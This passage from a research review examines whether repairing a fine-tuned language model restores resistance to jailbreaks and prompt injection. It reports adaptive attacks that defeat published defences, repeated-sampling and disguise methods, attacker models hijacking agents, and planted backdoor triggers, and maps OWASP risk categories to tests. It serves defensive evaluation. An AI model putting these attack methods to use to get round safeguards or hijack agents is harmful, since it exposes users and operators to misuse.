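Gemini 2.5 Flash looks almost immune in one test and the most vulnerable target in the other. Transfer is clearly possible, but with only eight pairs, a few unusual cases can have a large effect, so these numbers are too unstable to rank the models. Gemini's utility fell from 50.0% without an attack to 6.7% in the mixed test, so a user would probably notice that something was wrong.

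Shilov and colleagues also found that success varied widely between targets. The attacker trained on the SecAlign version of GPT-OSS-20B succeeded in 91% of cases against Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 75% against GPT-OSS-120B and none against Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5. They caution that a low rate here doesn't establish resistance to an attacker who trains on the target itself. Against GPT-5.6 Luna, for example, attackers trained on versions of GPT-OSS-20B succeeded at most 6% of the time in the main test, while one trained on Luna succeeded 36% of the time.

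Their results for Llama are the most relevant to repaired models, because the undefended model is the public ancestor of the SecAlign version. The attacker that practised on the ancestor had an ASR of 3.8% against the SecAlign version, compared with 81.6% for the attacker that practised on the SecAlign version itself. Tan and colleagues' jailbreaks transferred far better from ancestor to descendant, but they were designed to survive fine-tuning, and SecAlign's training specifically targets injections. As with jailbreaks, testing only with attacks developed on the ancestor can badly overestimate a model's resistance.

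### The measurement that is missing

None of the studies described above measured injection resistance in the same model before damage, after damage and after a repair aimed at refusals. Tests based on the OWASP threat lists found lower injection scores after fine-tuning, but they don't show whether restoring refusals raises them again. Results from the injection defences don't show this either, because those defences add a skill to an undamaged model instead of restoring a lost one.

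Whether restoring refusals protects against prompt injection may depend on the type of repair. Training on harmful questions and refusals gives a model no practice with untrusted data, so it seems unlikely to restore much resistance to injection. Safe LoRA and the merging methods move weights back towards the original model. If that model resisted some injections, they might recover part of its resistance, unless they don't change the relevant weights.

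A test could settle this by measuring the recovered share. Suppose the original model has an injection ASR of 20%, the damaged model 36% and the repaired model 34%. The repair has undone only 12.5% of the damage to injection resistance, even if its recovered share on plain requests is 95%. Testers would need to train a separate attacker on each of the three models, preferably more than once, and report both utility figures beside each ASR. Without the utility figures, a rise in ASR after the repair could be mistaken for lost security when the agent has only become able to use its tools again.

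## How large is the gap between a refusal rate and resistance to a determined attacker?

The gap can be tens of percentage points, even when the attacker has only ten attempts. In one experiment, a defended model gave harmful answers to 11 of 100 requests, but an attacker who could keep trying achieved 48 of the same 100 goals. Most of the increase came from the extra attempts and little from reading the model's replies. Attackers with more resources have succeeded against many published defences more than 90% of the time. None of these experiments tested a repaired model.

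### Ten attempts against a layered defence

*A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, November 2026) tested defences around two open models with their original safety training, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, without changing their weights. A self-reminder follows the user's message with a note telling the model to decline harmful requests. Spotlighting puts the message between markers and tells the model to treat everything inside them as data. The layered defence combines the two, then has the same model reread its answer in a fresh context and replace it with a refusal if it finds harm.

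The static test sent each of 300 HarmBench requests once. In the adaptive test, a small Mistral model wrote its own prompts for the same 300 goals. It had up to ten attempts at each goal and revised its prompt after reading each reply. The same classifier judged every answer in both tests. The table gives the share of goals reached.

| Defence | Qwen, static | Qwen, ten attempts | Llama, static | Llama, ten attempts |
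|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 74.3% | 21.7% | 47.7% |
| Self-reminder | 23.3% | 60.3% | 8.0% | 16.3% |
| Spotlighting | 20.3% | 56.7% | 7.0% | 31.3% |
| Layered | 9.7% | 45.0% | 4.0% | 11.7% |

The layered defence did best in every column, but the static test overstated its benefit on Qwen. The defence cut successful attacks on Qwen by 71% in the static test, but by only 39% when the attacker had ten attempts. It also doubled Qwen's refusals of harmless XSTest prompts, from 9.6% to 19.6%, and more than tripled Llama's, from 8.0% to 25.6%.

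A static test can also hide which of two defences is stronger. On Llama, the self-reminder and spotlighting looked equally good against fixed prompts, but the adaptive attacker beat spotlighting almost twice as often as it beat the self-reminder. Bayoumi and colleagues suggest that an attacker with several attempts can argue a model out of treating the message as data, but has less to argue against when the defence is a reminder about safety.

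### Disguise, repetition and feedback

Unlike the static test, the adaptive attacker could disguise the request, try again, and learn from the replies. To isolate the effect of the replies, Bayoumi and colleagues repeated the attack on 100 of the goals with Qwen's answers hidden, so the attacker learned only that each attempt had failed.

| Goals reached out of 100 | No defence | Layered defence |
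|---|---|---|
| One fixed prompt | 33 | 11 |
| Up to ten attempts, replies hidden | 70 | 41 |
| Up to ten attempts, replies visible | 72 | 48 |

Without a defence, the adaptive attacker achieved 39 more goals than the static attack, and 37 of that gain came without seeing any replies. With the layered defence, the gain was 37 goals, 30 of which came without seeing replies. Seeing the replies added 2 goals without a defence and 7 with it, differences small enough to be chance.

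The ten prompts were all different, so the extra attempts also gave the attacker more disguises to try. A single disguise from this attacker made little difference, since the success rate of its first attempt was within 7 percentage points of the fixed prompt's for every combination of model and defence.

Other disguises work much better on the first try. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested an attack that wraps the request in a layered science-fiction story. With one answer per request, it raised the ASR from 0% to 30% on Llama 2 7B and from 0% to 50% on Qwen3-8B. Another attack, which puts twenty examples of compliance before the request, left the ASR on Llama 2 at 0%.

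Repeating a harmful request unchanged can be enough to get a harmful answer. Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 each of the same 50 AdvBench requests 100 times at a temperature of 0.8, the default in Ollama, a program for running open models. No request had succeeded with one answer each, but with 100 answers, the judge classified at least one as harmful for half the requests. When the researchers informally read the answers themselves, they put the figure at 42%. Human checking matters here because a judge with 100 chances to make a mistake on each request can produce many false successes.

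The small effect of feedback in the Qwen experiment may reflect the attacker's limits more than the value of feedback. The attacker, a small Mistral model, saw only the first 500 characters of each reply, and a refusal usually contains little useful information. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, found a clearer benefit at OpenAI. They gave an attacking model the same number of queries either as independent attempts or as a sequence in which it could learn from each result. The sequence succeeded more often, and its lead grew with the number of queries. That attacker received richer feedback and was trying to make a model break its developer's instructions. Feedback probably matters more to a capable attacker with many attempts than to a weak one with ten.

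### Why repeated attempts are not independent

If every attempt has the same probability of success $p$, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

With $k=10$, the static rate of 11% for the defended Qwen model gives $1-0.89^{10}\approx 69\%$, and the undefended rate of 33% gives $1-0.67^{10}\approx 98\%$. Bayoumi and colleagues observed much lower rates of 48% and 72%, respectively.

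The main problem is that 11% averages over requests of unequal difficulty. Suppose half the requests never succeed and the other half succeed 22% of the time. The average is still 11%, but ten attempts at each request succeed on only $0.5\times(1-0.78^{10})\approx 46\%$ of them, because extra attempts don't help with the half that never succeed.

When difficulty varies, a failed attempt is evidence that the request is a hard one, so the next attempt is also more likely to fail. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, describe this variation with a Beta distribution, a flexible curve for probabilities whose shape depends on two numbers, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The expected share of goals reached in $k$ attempts is then

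$$1-\prod_{j=0}^{k-1}\frac{\beta+j}{\alpha+\beta+j}.$$

Each factor is the chance that an attempt fails after $j$ earlier failures. With $\alpha=0.5$ and $\beta=4$, the first attempt succeeds about 11% of the time. After nine failures, the tenth succeeds only 3.7% of the time, and the ten attempts together achieve 48% of the goals. These values are illustrative, not estimated from the Qwen experiment, but they show that unequal difficulty alone could explain the shortfall. An attacking model may also keep producing variations on one disguise, which fail for the same reason.

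Applying the simple formula to each request separately can cause the opposite error. Feng and colleagues made 100 attempts at each of 159 HarmBench requests and used the results to predict the ASR after 1,000. Predictions from the simple formula, using each request's observed rate, were off by 12.0 percentage points on average and almost always too low. A request with no successes in 100 attempts gets a probability of zero, even though it might succeed on attempt 500. The Beta method reduced the average error to 1.7 points.

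No single curve fits every attack. In the experiments in *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), some requests succeeded on nearly every attempt and many failed on all 100, which one Beta distribution could not reproduce. In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) made up to 10,000 attempts per request on two Qwen models, adding random noise to the model's internal representation of the prompt. With stricter judging, up to 43 of 400 requests never succeeded. Random variation therefore doesn't overcome every refusal, though a deliberate search may succeed where noise fails.

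The number of attempts can also change which attack looks strongest. On GPT-4.1 mini, Feng and colleagues found that randomly changing letters in the request did worse on the first attempt than adding suffixes from a trained model. It was ahead by the fifteenth attempt, and after 1,000 it had achieved 93% of the goals, compared with 75% for the suffixes.

Unequal difficulty also matters when comparing an original model with a repaired one. Suppose both give harmful answers to 2% of plain requests on the first try. In the original model, two requests out of 100 always succeed and the others never do, so the rate stays at 2% however often the attacker asks. In the repaired model, every request has a 2% chance on each attempt, so about 87% of requests succeed at least once in 100 attempts each. A test with one answer per request would give the two models the same refusal rate. Testers can tell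 them apart by sampling each request many times and reporting the share that succeed at least once within 1, 10 and 100 attempts.

### Twelve defences that failed against adaptive attacks

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) gave attackers much more freedom. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations attacked twelve published defences. They could use gradient search, reinforcement learning, genetic search or human attackers, and they chose the attack they thought most likely to work against each defence.

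Three of the defences train the model itself, so they are the closest to realignment. Meta SecAlign's reported attack success rate on AgentDojo's fixed injections was 2%, and the genetic search raised it to 96%. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning defeated circuit breakers, which target jailbreaks, on 100% of HarmBench requests. The same kind of attacker defeated StruQ in every case.

Two of the other defences also failed almost completely. RPO adds an optimised safety prompt, and the trained attacker beat it 98% of the time. Data Sentinel checks whether incoming text stops a model from repeating a secret key. Its developers had reported that it missed almost no attacks, but Nasr and colleagues bypassed it every time.

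The remaining seven defences were tested on AgentDojo with several models. The search could use up to 800 queries for each of 80 cases, and the fixed attack was a standard template.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | Gemini 2.5 Pro, utility | GPT-5 mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 74% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 75% | 47% |
| Repeating the user's request after the data | 21% | 95% | 73% | 69% |
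| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 72% | 75% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% | 59% | 56% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15% | 90% | 39% | 81% |
| MELON (runs the agent twice and compares its actions) | 0% | 89% | 58% | 71% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 39% | 49% |

The fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 mini, even without a defence, but the search reached a 75% success rate on the undefended model. The fixed attack's zero success rate was therefore a very poor measure of that model's resistance. On Gemini, PIGuard was the most resistant defence, but it almost halved the number of tasks the agent completed.

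Nasr and colleagues warn that their attack success rates are not comparable across the twelve defences. They largely followed each defence's original evaluation, so the benchmarks, goals and attacks differ. A rate of 98% against RPO and 71% against PIGuard therefore doesn't show that PIGuard is the better defence. They also wanted to know whether each defence could fail, not how much effort that would take.

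When the search succeeded, it typically needed 14 queries against the undefended Llama 3.3 70B and 37 against the Meta SecAlign version. By this rough measure, the training more than doubled the attacker's effort.

Attackers also succeed more often when they know how a defence works. Against MELON on Llama 3.3 70B, the automated search succeeded 76% of the time without that knowledge and 95% with it. People can do better than the search. In a competition with more than 500 participants, at least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that the search also tried, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. An adaptive test that relies on one automated attack may therefore underestimate what a determined attacker can do.

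### Recent commercial models

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) compared four families of attack on Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, using 7,826 harmful requests. A revised version added Fable 5.1. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models from different companies rated the answer harmful.

| Attack family | Method | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
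|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | Searches a branching tree of rewrites | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| PAIR | Rewrites a prompt repeatedly after refusals | 7.7% | 4.7% | Not tested |
| PAP | Rewords the request persuasively, without feedback | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| h4rm3l | Applies fixed disguises such as encodings and role-play | 0.2% | 0.04% | Not tested |

The fixed disguises almost never worked. TAP succeeded about 50 times as often on Opus 4.8 and well over 100 times as often on Fable 5. The PAIR results are less complete because those runs covered only some categories of harm.

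Fable 5.1 is the newest of the three models, but it was the least resistant to TAP and PAP combined. Persuasion worked on it almost as often as a full search. The combined success rate was 45.6% for requests about psychological manipulation, compared with an overall average of 8.2%. Franco used a different attacking model for Fable 5.1, so the exact size of its decline in resistance from Fable 5 is uncertain.

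The study also shows how a high refusal rate can be mistaken for resistance. Across TAP and PAP, Fable 5 returned an empty response to 44% of the prompts, compared with 9% for Opus 4.8. Among the prompts that got a reply, TAP succeeded at nearly the same rate on both models, 9.7% on Fable 5 and 10.1% on Opus 4.8. Most of Fable 5's advantage against TAP therefore came from declining to reply. An empty response is still protection, since it gives the attacker nothing, but it doesn't make the model's other replies safer. Against PAP, which uses persuasion, Fable 5 kept its advantage even among the prompts it answered, with an attack success rate of 0.7% compared with 3.1% for Opus 4.8.

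Rates below 10% are lower than those in *The Attacker Moves Second*, but they came from much smaller attacks. Franco's TAP search went only three steps deep. About half its successes against Fable 5 came at the first step, so further steps would probably have found fewer and fewer, though a different kind of attack might have found more.

OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6 also depend heavily on the attack. Wallace and colleagues trained an attacking model, GPT-Red, on prompt injection and jailbreaks, then trained GPT-5.6 on its injections. An existing collection of human-written injections no longer worked on GPT-5.6 at all, and new injections that GPT-Red wrote for similar scenarios succeeded less than 4% of the time. But on several harder sets of attacks held out of training, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks, depending on the set, although labeling errors may explain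 some of the failures. The 4% figure is an average over attempts, so the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds could be higher.

### How realistic is an attacker with unlimited attempts?

Nasr and colleagues assume, as is usual in security research, that the attacker has plenty of computing power. They consider a defence insecure if it fails after a day of work on a cluster of graphics processors. One objection is that few real attackers go that far, and that companies also protect their models with filters, monitoring and account bans. Franco notes that his tests did not include such safeguards, which would lower the rates he measured. Wallace and colleagues make the same point about GPT-5.6.

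This is a good objection for models that a company runs itself. Much of the attacker's success comes from repetition, so limiting the number of attempts should help. In the Beta example above, banning the attacker after three attempts would lower the share of goals reached from 48% to 25%. But a ban works only if the provider notices the attempts and the attacker can't open another account. None of these studies measured the effect of bans.

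Filters have been tested more often, with mixed results. The first version of the defence by Bayoumi and colleagues protected the model only when a classifier flagged a prompt as risky. The classifier passed 116 of the 300 harmful requests as safe, and those requests accounted for 73% of the successful attacks. Nasr and colleagues used a search that beat all four filters most of the time, but it had access to each filter's verdict and confidence score, which a real provider would probably hide. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

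The argument about limited budgets is weaker, because many of these attacks needed few resources. In the AgentDojo tests, successful searches typically took between 13 and 110 queries, depending on the model and defence. Bayoumi and colleagues needed about four minutes per goal, running both the attacker and the target on one consumer graphics card.

An attacker can also practise without the provider seeing the attempts. OpenAI had GPT-Red practise on a simulation of an AI agent that ran a vending machine in its office. GPT-Red then attacked the real agent and achieved all three of its goals, including cutting the price of an expensive item to $0.50 and cancelling another customer's order.

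### Repaired models without filters or bans

A company that hosts a repaired model can filter its answers, limit attempts and close accounts. But an attacker may still be able to use the public model that the repaired one was built from to develop prompts that are likely to transfer.

If the company publishes the repaired weights, it loses even those protections. Anyone can run the model without a filter, nobody can ban them, and they can make as many attempts as their hardware allows. They can also write the start of the answer for the model or fine-tune the refusals away again. The worst case is therefore realistic for published weights. The refusal rate still describes what ordinary users will see, which matters for accidental harm, but it is weak evidence of how the model will respond to someone determined to misuse it.

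Someone deploying a repaired model could add a layered defence like the one tested on Qwen and Llama, which held up much better on Llama. The last layer depends on the model's ability to recognise harm in its own answers. Fine-tuning and repair might change that ability, so results from the original model may not carry over to the repaired one.

A direct test would run the same adaptive attacker separately against the original, damaged and repaired models and calculate the recovered share for each number of attempts. If the ASRs on the first attempt were 2%, 60% and 4%, the recovered share would be 97%. If they rose to 20%, 95% and 65% after ten attempts, the share would fall to 40%. The repair would then look almost complete in a static test but less than half complete against a modest attacker. The eight adaptive runs on Qwen and Llama took about 165 hours in total, so three runs of the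 same size would take roughly 60 hours on one consumer graphics card.

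## What do the OWASP lists add to such a test?

The OWASP lists help testers notice risks that a refusal test leaves out, such as planted triggers and leaked system prompts. They don't explain how to measure those risks, and some studies that scored models by category measured something else. Three of the ten categories for language models concern only the application or its components, so no test of a repaired model can cover them.

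OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit foundation best known for its Top 10 list of web application risks. Two of its later lists cover AI. The Machine Learning Security Top 10, a 2023 draft, covers machine learning in general, including image classifiers, while the Top 10 for LLM Applications covers software built on large language models. Both lists help developers and security teams decide which risks to work on first.

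### Why ML07 isn't about transfer attacks

Three entries in the machine learning list matter for repaired models:

- *ML01, input manipulation attack:* someone alters what the model reads so that it gives the wrong output.
- *ML06, AI supply chain attacks:* someone tampers with a component that the developer gets from elsewhere, such as a model or a software library.
- *ML07, transfer learning attack:* someone uses a model's training on one task to make it misbehave on another.

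Transfer learning means training an existing model further for a new purpose, usually by fine-tuning. Security Boulevard's *Reviewing the OWASP Machine Learning Top 10 Risks* (2023) therefore describes ML07 as a risk of fine-tuning a pre-trained model. The harm passes to the fine-tuned model through the pre-trained weights.

A transfer attack, by contrast, changes only the prompt and not the target's training, so it is closer to ML01. Citing ML07 for a GCG suffix that works on two models confuses two meanings of "transfer".

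The two ideas can apply to the same model. The prompts that Tan and colleagues built on public ancestors probably worked on the descendants because fine-tuning had left some weaknesses in place. But nobody had planted those weaknesses, and the attack was still a prompt. An attack that changes only the input falls under ML01, while one that changes the training data or the weights fits ML06 or ML07 better.

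*Safety at One Shot* tested whether a planted backdoor trigger survived the repair, which is close to a test for ML07. A provider who hosts a model from an unknown source also faces ML06, because the weights may already contain a trigger.

OWASP's repository gives the machine learning list Incubator status, the label for early-stage projects. An unsigned web page, *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*, describes it as a dormant draft at version 0.3. OWASP's two flagship AI projects are the AI Exchange, a guide to AI security and privacy, and the GenAI Security Project, which publishes the LLM list. The older machine learning list is still in use, though. FINOS's *OWASP ML Security Top 10*, part of an AI governance framework for the finance industry, includes both ML06 and ML07. Writers can use the list's terms if they call it a draft.

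### The 2026 list for language models

The current LLM list dates from early August 2026. These are its ten categories, with their ranks in the previous edition:

| 2026 | Category | 2025 | The risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | 1 | Input changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer didn't intend |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | The system exposes confidential data |
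| 3 | Excessive agency | 6 | The system can do damage because it has too many functions, permissions or too much autonomy |
| 4 | Supply chain | 3 | Someone tampers with third-party models, data or adapters |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | 4 | Manipulated training data or weights introduce flaws |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | 10 | Uncontrolled use disrupts the service, runs up costs or lets someone copy the model |
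| 7 | Misinformation | 9 | False but credible output influences a decision |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | 7 | Users obtain instructions or other text meant only for the model |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | Flaws in the search index behind the model let attackers plant or extract information |
| 10 | Improper output handling | 5 | The application passes the model's output on without checking it |

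Hidden context exposure, formerly called system prompt leakage, now also covers developer instructions, tool descriptions and policy information, according to SC Media. Improper output handling fell furthest on the list, and unbounded consumption rose most.

Earlier editions relied on practitioners' judgement. For this one, the project also collected 7,714 incidents from public databases of software vulnerabilities and AI harms, and classified 6,639 of them. The practitioners' vote counts for about 75% of the final ranking, and the incidents count for 25%.

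The list's two leads, Lambros and Wilson (2026), describe the analysis in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, which isn't an official OWASP release. They corrected each category's count for the mistakes of the classifier that sorted the incidents. For example, if a classifier labels 100 incidents as data leaks, but only 80% of those labels are right and it finds only half of all leaks, the real number is about $100\times0.8/0.5=160$.

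The vote and the incidents agree only weakly. Lambros and Wilson report a Cohen's kappa of about 0.20, with a 90% interval that includes 0. A kappa of 0 is the agreement expected by chance, and 1 is complete agreement. If each ranking picked ten of 20 candidate risks, a kappa of 0.20 would mean that the two selections shared six, compared with the five expected by chance.

The disagreement is clearest for prompt injection. It has ranked first in every edition, but on incidents alone it wouldn't make the top ten, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP attributes the low count to teams working hard to stop injections, so that fewer clean exploits reach a public database. That is plausible, but the count would also be low if injections were less common. Either way, the rank matters little to someone testing a repaired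 model, because it reflects how much a risk worries practitioners across many applications, and a particular model may have quite different weaknesses.

### One entry for two weaknesses

OWASP's prompt injection entry also covers jailbreaks. Trend Micro's *What are the OWASP Top 10 risks for LLMs?* describes jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection in its summary of the 2025 edition, and TechFeed lists direct and indirect jailbreaks under the 2026 entry.

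Damianakis and Psounis (2026) argue in *SoK*, a survey of injection techniques, that jailbreaks and injections overlap but neither category contains the other. For example, a disguised harmful request to a model with no system prompt is a jailbreak but not an injection, because there are no application instructions to override.

The difference matters for repaired models because a repair may fix one weakness and leave the other. In the K2 experiment described earlier, safety training greatly improved resistance to jailbreaks but barely changed the injection score. Both results fall under OWASP's first category, but averaging them would wrongly suggest a moderate improvement in each.

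### CyberLLMInstruct

Researchers sometimes use the ten OWASP categories as the sections of a test. *Benchmarking LLAMA Model Security Against OWASP Top 10 For LLM Applications* (2026) tested five Llama models and five versions of Llama Guard with 100 prompts, ten per category. Ten prompts can reveal a glaring weakness but are too few to establish strong resistance. Even if none of the ten succeeds, the 95% Wilson interval for the true success rate extends to 28%.

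In a larger study, *CyberLLMInstruct*, ElZemity, Arief and Li (2025) used the 2025 categories to measure how fine-tuning affects safety. They built a dataset of 54,928 instructions and answers about cyber security. They call the data "pseudo-malicious" because the answers give attack steps and code outlines but no working malware. Of the data, 35% covers malware and 25% covers phishing and other social engineering.

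They fine-tuned seven open models on this dataset: Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Phi 3 Mini. They tested the models with DeepEval, a tool that generates attacks automatically. The test combined each of 25 vulnerabilities with 11 attack enhancements, such as encoding the request or spreading it over several turns, for a total of 275 attacks. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the attacks and GPT-4o judged the answers. The scores are averages over five runs.

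All seven models became less safe. On a scale where 1 is safest, Llama 3.1 8B's score for prompt injection fell from 0.95 to 0.15.

A fall that large is unlikely to be noise, but it's hard to say what caused it. Prompt injection was both a category in this test and a technique for strengthening attacks in other categories. A model that became more likely to write harmful text could therefore score lower on prompt injection without becoming worse at distinguishing instructions from data.

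It is also unclear which versions of the models the study started with. Its references link to the pretrained versions of most of them, which have had no alignment training. In later work, the same researchers say their original models often rejected harmful requests quickly, which sounds more like chat versions. Anyone repeating the experiment should state the exact version, because a model that never learned to refuse can't show whether refusals were lost.

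CyberLLMInstruct tested only original and damaged models. It is evidence that fine-tuning can lower a score labelled "prompt injection", but it doesn't show whether a repair raises that score again.

### Scores that don't match their categories

Data and model poisoning means tampering with training data or weights. *CyberLLMInstruct* scored it by whether the model's output contained bias, toxicity, illegal activity, graphic content or threats to personal safety. These criteria mostly test refusal, and a poisoned model can do well on them. For example, Qi and colleagues trained a model with a three-word trigger, and it rarely gave very harmful answers unless the trigger was present. A model can also produce toxic text without any tampering.

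ElZemity and colleagues had no separate test for the supply chain category and assessed it indirectly, through poisoning, data leaks and excessive functions. But a model's answers don't show whether its adapter came from a trustworthy source or whether someone replaced the file in transit. Checking this requires inspecting the files and their origin.

Some of the other scores overlap. The tests for sensitive information disclosure included four types of prompt leakage, and system prompt leakage was also a separate category with four types. If these were the same tests, one weakness lowered both scores.

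The researchers also used garak, an open-source tool that sends a model many prepared attacks. Their selection for prompt injection combined well-known role-play jailbreaks, attempts to hijack the model's task, and instructions hidden in other text. This mixture makes a single score hard to interpret. For vector and embedding weaknesses, they used requests to repeat text, along with questions about prime numbers and connections in a graph. Such questions can expose reasoning errors, but they don't involve a search index, so the result is weak evidence about the risk that OWASP describes.

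Misinformation was a better match. The garak tests checked whether a model accepted false claims and whether it invented software packages, and a model can make both mistakes by itself.

### An attempt to keep models safe

The same researchers, ElZemity and colleagues, later looked for a way to prevent the damage. In *Analysing Safety Risks in LLMs Fine-Tuned with Pseudo-Malicious Cyber Security Data* (2025), they had the open model DeepSeek-R1 reword every example in the dataset, after many commercial models had refused. The new versions kept the technical content and added warnings about misuse, statements about the law and explanations of how defenders could use the information.

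The researchers trained one copy of each model on the original data and another on the reworded data. They did this for four models: Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and an 8-billion-weight version of DeepSeek R1. The test consisted of 14,395 garak cases in seven categories, because garak didn't support the other three. The table gives the failure rates of Llama 3 8B in five of those categories:

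| Category | Test cases | Original | Fine-tuned on original data | Fine-tuned on reworded data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data and model poisoning | 2,170 | 11.8% | 69.5% | 11.5% |
| Improper output handling | 1,280 | 8.4% | 48.5% | 4.7% |
| Excessive agency | 60 | 12.8% | 61.8% | 9.3% |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | 1,180 | 20.0% | 61.9% | 6.5% |
| Misinformation | 3,910 | 14.9% | 72.9% | 19.7% |

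The other models followed the same pattern. For sensitive information disclosure, failure rates were 55.6% to 63.0% after training on the original data and 11.0% to 13.4% after training on the reworded data. The lowest failure rate for prompt injection was 4.2%, in the DeepSeek model trained on the reworded data.

The experiment shows that rewording the data can prevent most of the damage, but not that it can repair a damaged model, because the safer models started from the original weights and never went through the damaging training. A provider who receives an already damaged model therefore can't use the result directly, although it would be easy to test whether training on the reworded data also repairs the damage.

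Misinformation was the exception, as all four models trained on reworded data still failed more often than the originals, by between 1.4 and 5.2 percentage points. This isn't surprising, because warnings about misuse give a model no practice in checking facts. The apparent improvement in excessive agency over the original Llama model amounts to about two of 60 cases.

The low failure rates may also overstate how safe the models are. Since the reworded examples kept the technical content, a model trained on them might give much the same information with a warning attached. Whether that counts as a failure depends on the detector, and one that looks for cautious phrases could miss it. The garak tests took about as long on these models as on the originals (65 minutes for Mistral, against 69 for the original and 112 for the damaged version). ElZemity and colleagues attribute the damaged models'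 longer times to more detailed answers. The shorter times could mean that the safer models refused more often, so a measure of over-refusal would have been useful.

### Which defence stops which attack?

In *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (June 2026), Maiorano built small simulated applications with different defences and attacked them with 17 probes from five OWASP categories. The applications contained no language model and just repeated the prompt and exposed planted secrets and unprotected tools.

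One application had a refusal filter that blocked messages matching any of eight patterns common in jailbreaks. Another had budget limits, which capped the length of answers, the choice of model and the number of requests per second. A third had both, plus a login for its tools and a filter that removed credentials. The table counts the vulnerable behaviours found, which can exceed the number of probes because each probe could go to several addresses:

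| Category (2025 name) | No defence | Refusal filter | Budget limits | All defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection (jailbreaks) | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Excessive agency | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| System prompt leakage | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unbounded consumption | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The refusal filter did nothing for three of the five categories. An application with perfect refusals could still leave its tools open to anyone.

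The budget limits also blocked jailbreaks, but only because the testing tool sent its probes too fast. Nothing in the limits can detect a jailbreak. Once the tool exceeded five requests per second, the application rejected everything. When Maiorano sent a larger set of 60 prompts slowly enough to stay under that rate, the budget limits blocked none of them. Testers who see an attack fail should therefore check what stopped it.

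The larger set also showed that the refusal filter relied on telltale words. Maiorano had Gemini 2.5 Flash reword each of the 60 prompts five times without those words. The filter then blocked 5% of jailbreaks, down from 20%, and 0% of system prompt leakage attempts, down from 25%. The samples are small, with 20 original prompts for jailbreaks and eight for system prompt leakage.

The filter stopped every jailbreak among the original 17 probes but only four of 20 in the larger set, even before those were reworded. Changing the test set reduced the filter's apparent coverage more than paraphrasing did.

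Maiorano also put a real model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, behind the full set of defences and got identical blocking rates. He concludes that the model's own alignment added nothing measurable in this setup. But the test counted a prompt as blocked only if the application returned the filter's fixed refusal or an error code, so Gemini could have refused in its own words without changing the score. The study is good evidence that simple filters are brittle, but it can't show whether trained refusals are brittle in the same way.

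A similar experiment would be easy to run on a repaired model. Testers could reword each attack several times, check that its meaning hasn't changed, and compare how much the number of blocked attacks falls for the original, damaged and repaired models. If it falls much more for the repaired model than for the original, the repair probably tied refusal to particular wording.

### Turning the categories into tests

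The next table turns the 2026 categories into tests for a repaired model. "Partly" means that the model contributes to the risk, but the software around it determines much of the outcome.

| Category | Test for the original, damaged and repaired models | Is testing the model enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Jailbreaks and injections, with a separate score for each | Partly |
| Sensitive information disclosure | Put invented personal records in the fine-tuning data and try to extract them | Partly |
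| Excessive agency | Provide simulated tools and count harmful actions that the task didn't require | Partly |
| Supply chain | None; check the origin and integrity of weights, adapters and data | No, whole application only |
| Data and model poisoning | Plant a known trigger before the repair, then test with and without it | Partly |
| Unbounded consumption | Measure answer length on prompts that invite endless output | Partly |
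| Misinformation | Ask questions with known answers, including some with false premises | Mostly |
| Hidden context exposure | Put a harmless secret in the system prompt and try to obtain it | Partly |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | None; test the search index and who can read or change it | No, whole application only |
| Improper output handling | None; check what other software does with unsafe output | No, whole application only |

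Restoring refusals should help mainly with the jailbreaks in the first row, and may also help when an agent is asked to take an openly harmful action. There is little reason to expect it to remove a planted trigger, improve factual accuracy or protect a harmless-looking secret, so those rows need their own results. Combining all ten rows into an "OWASP score" would hide changes in the few rows that a repair is likely to affect.

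Some attacks fit more than one row. If an attacker plants a document in a search index, the index is the weak point in the application, but the document acts on the model as an indirect injection. Testers can measure the effect of the injection without building the index, by giving the document to the model directly.

According to Respan, OWASP puts risks in its LLM list when the model is a component of an application, and in a separate Top 10 for agents once the model has tools, memory and effects on other systems. A repaired model that will run as an agent therefore needs tests drawn from both lists.

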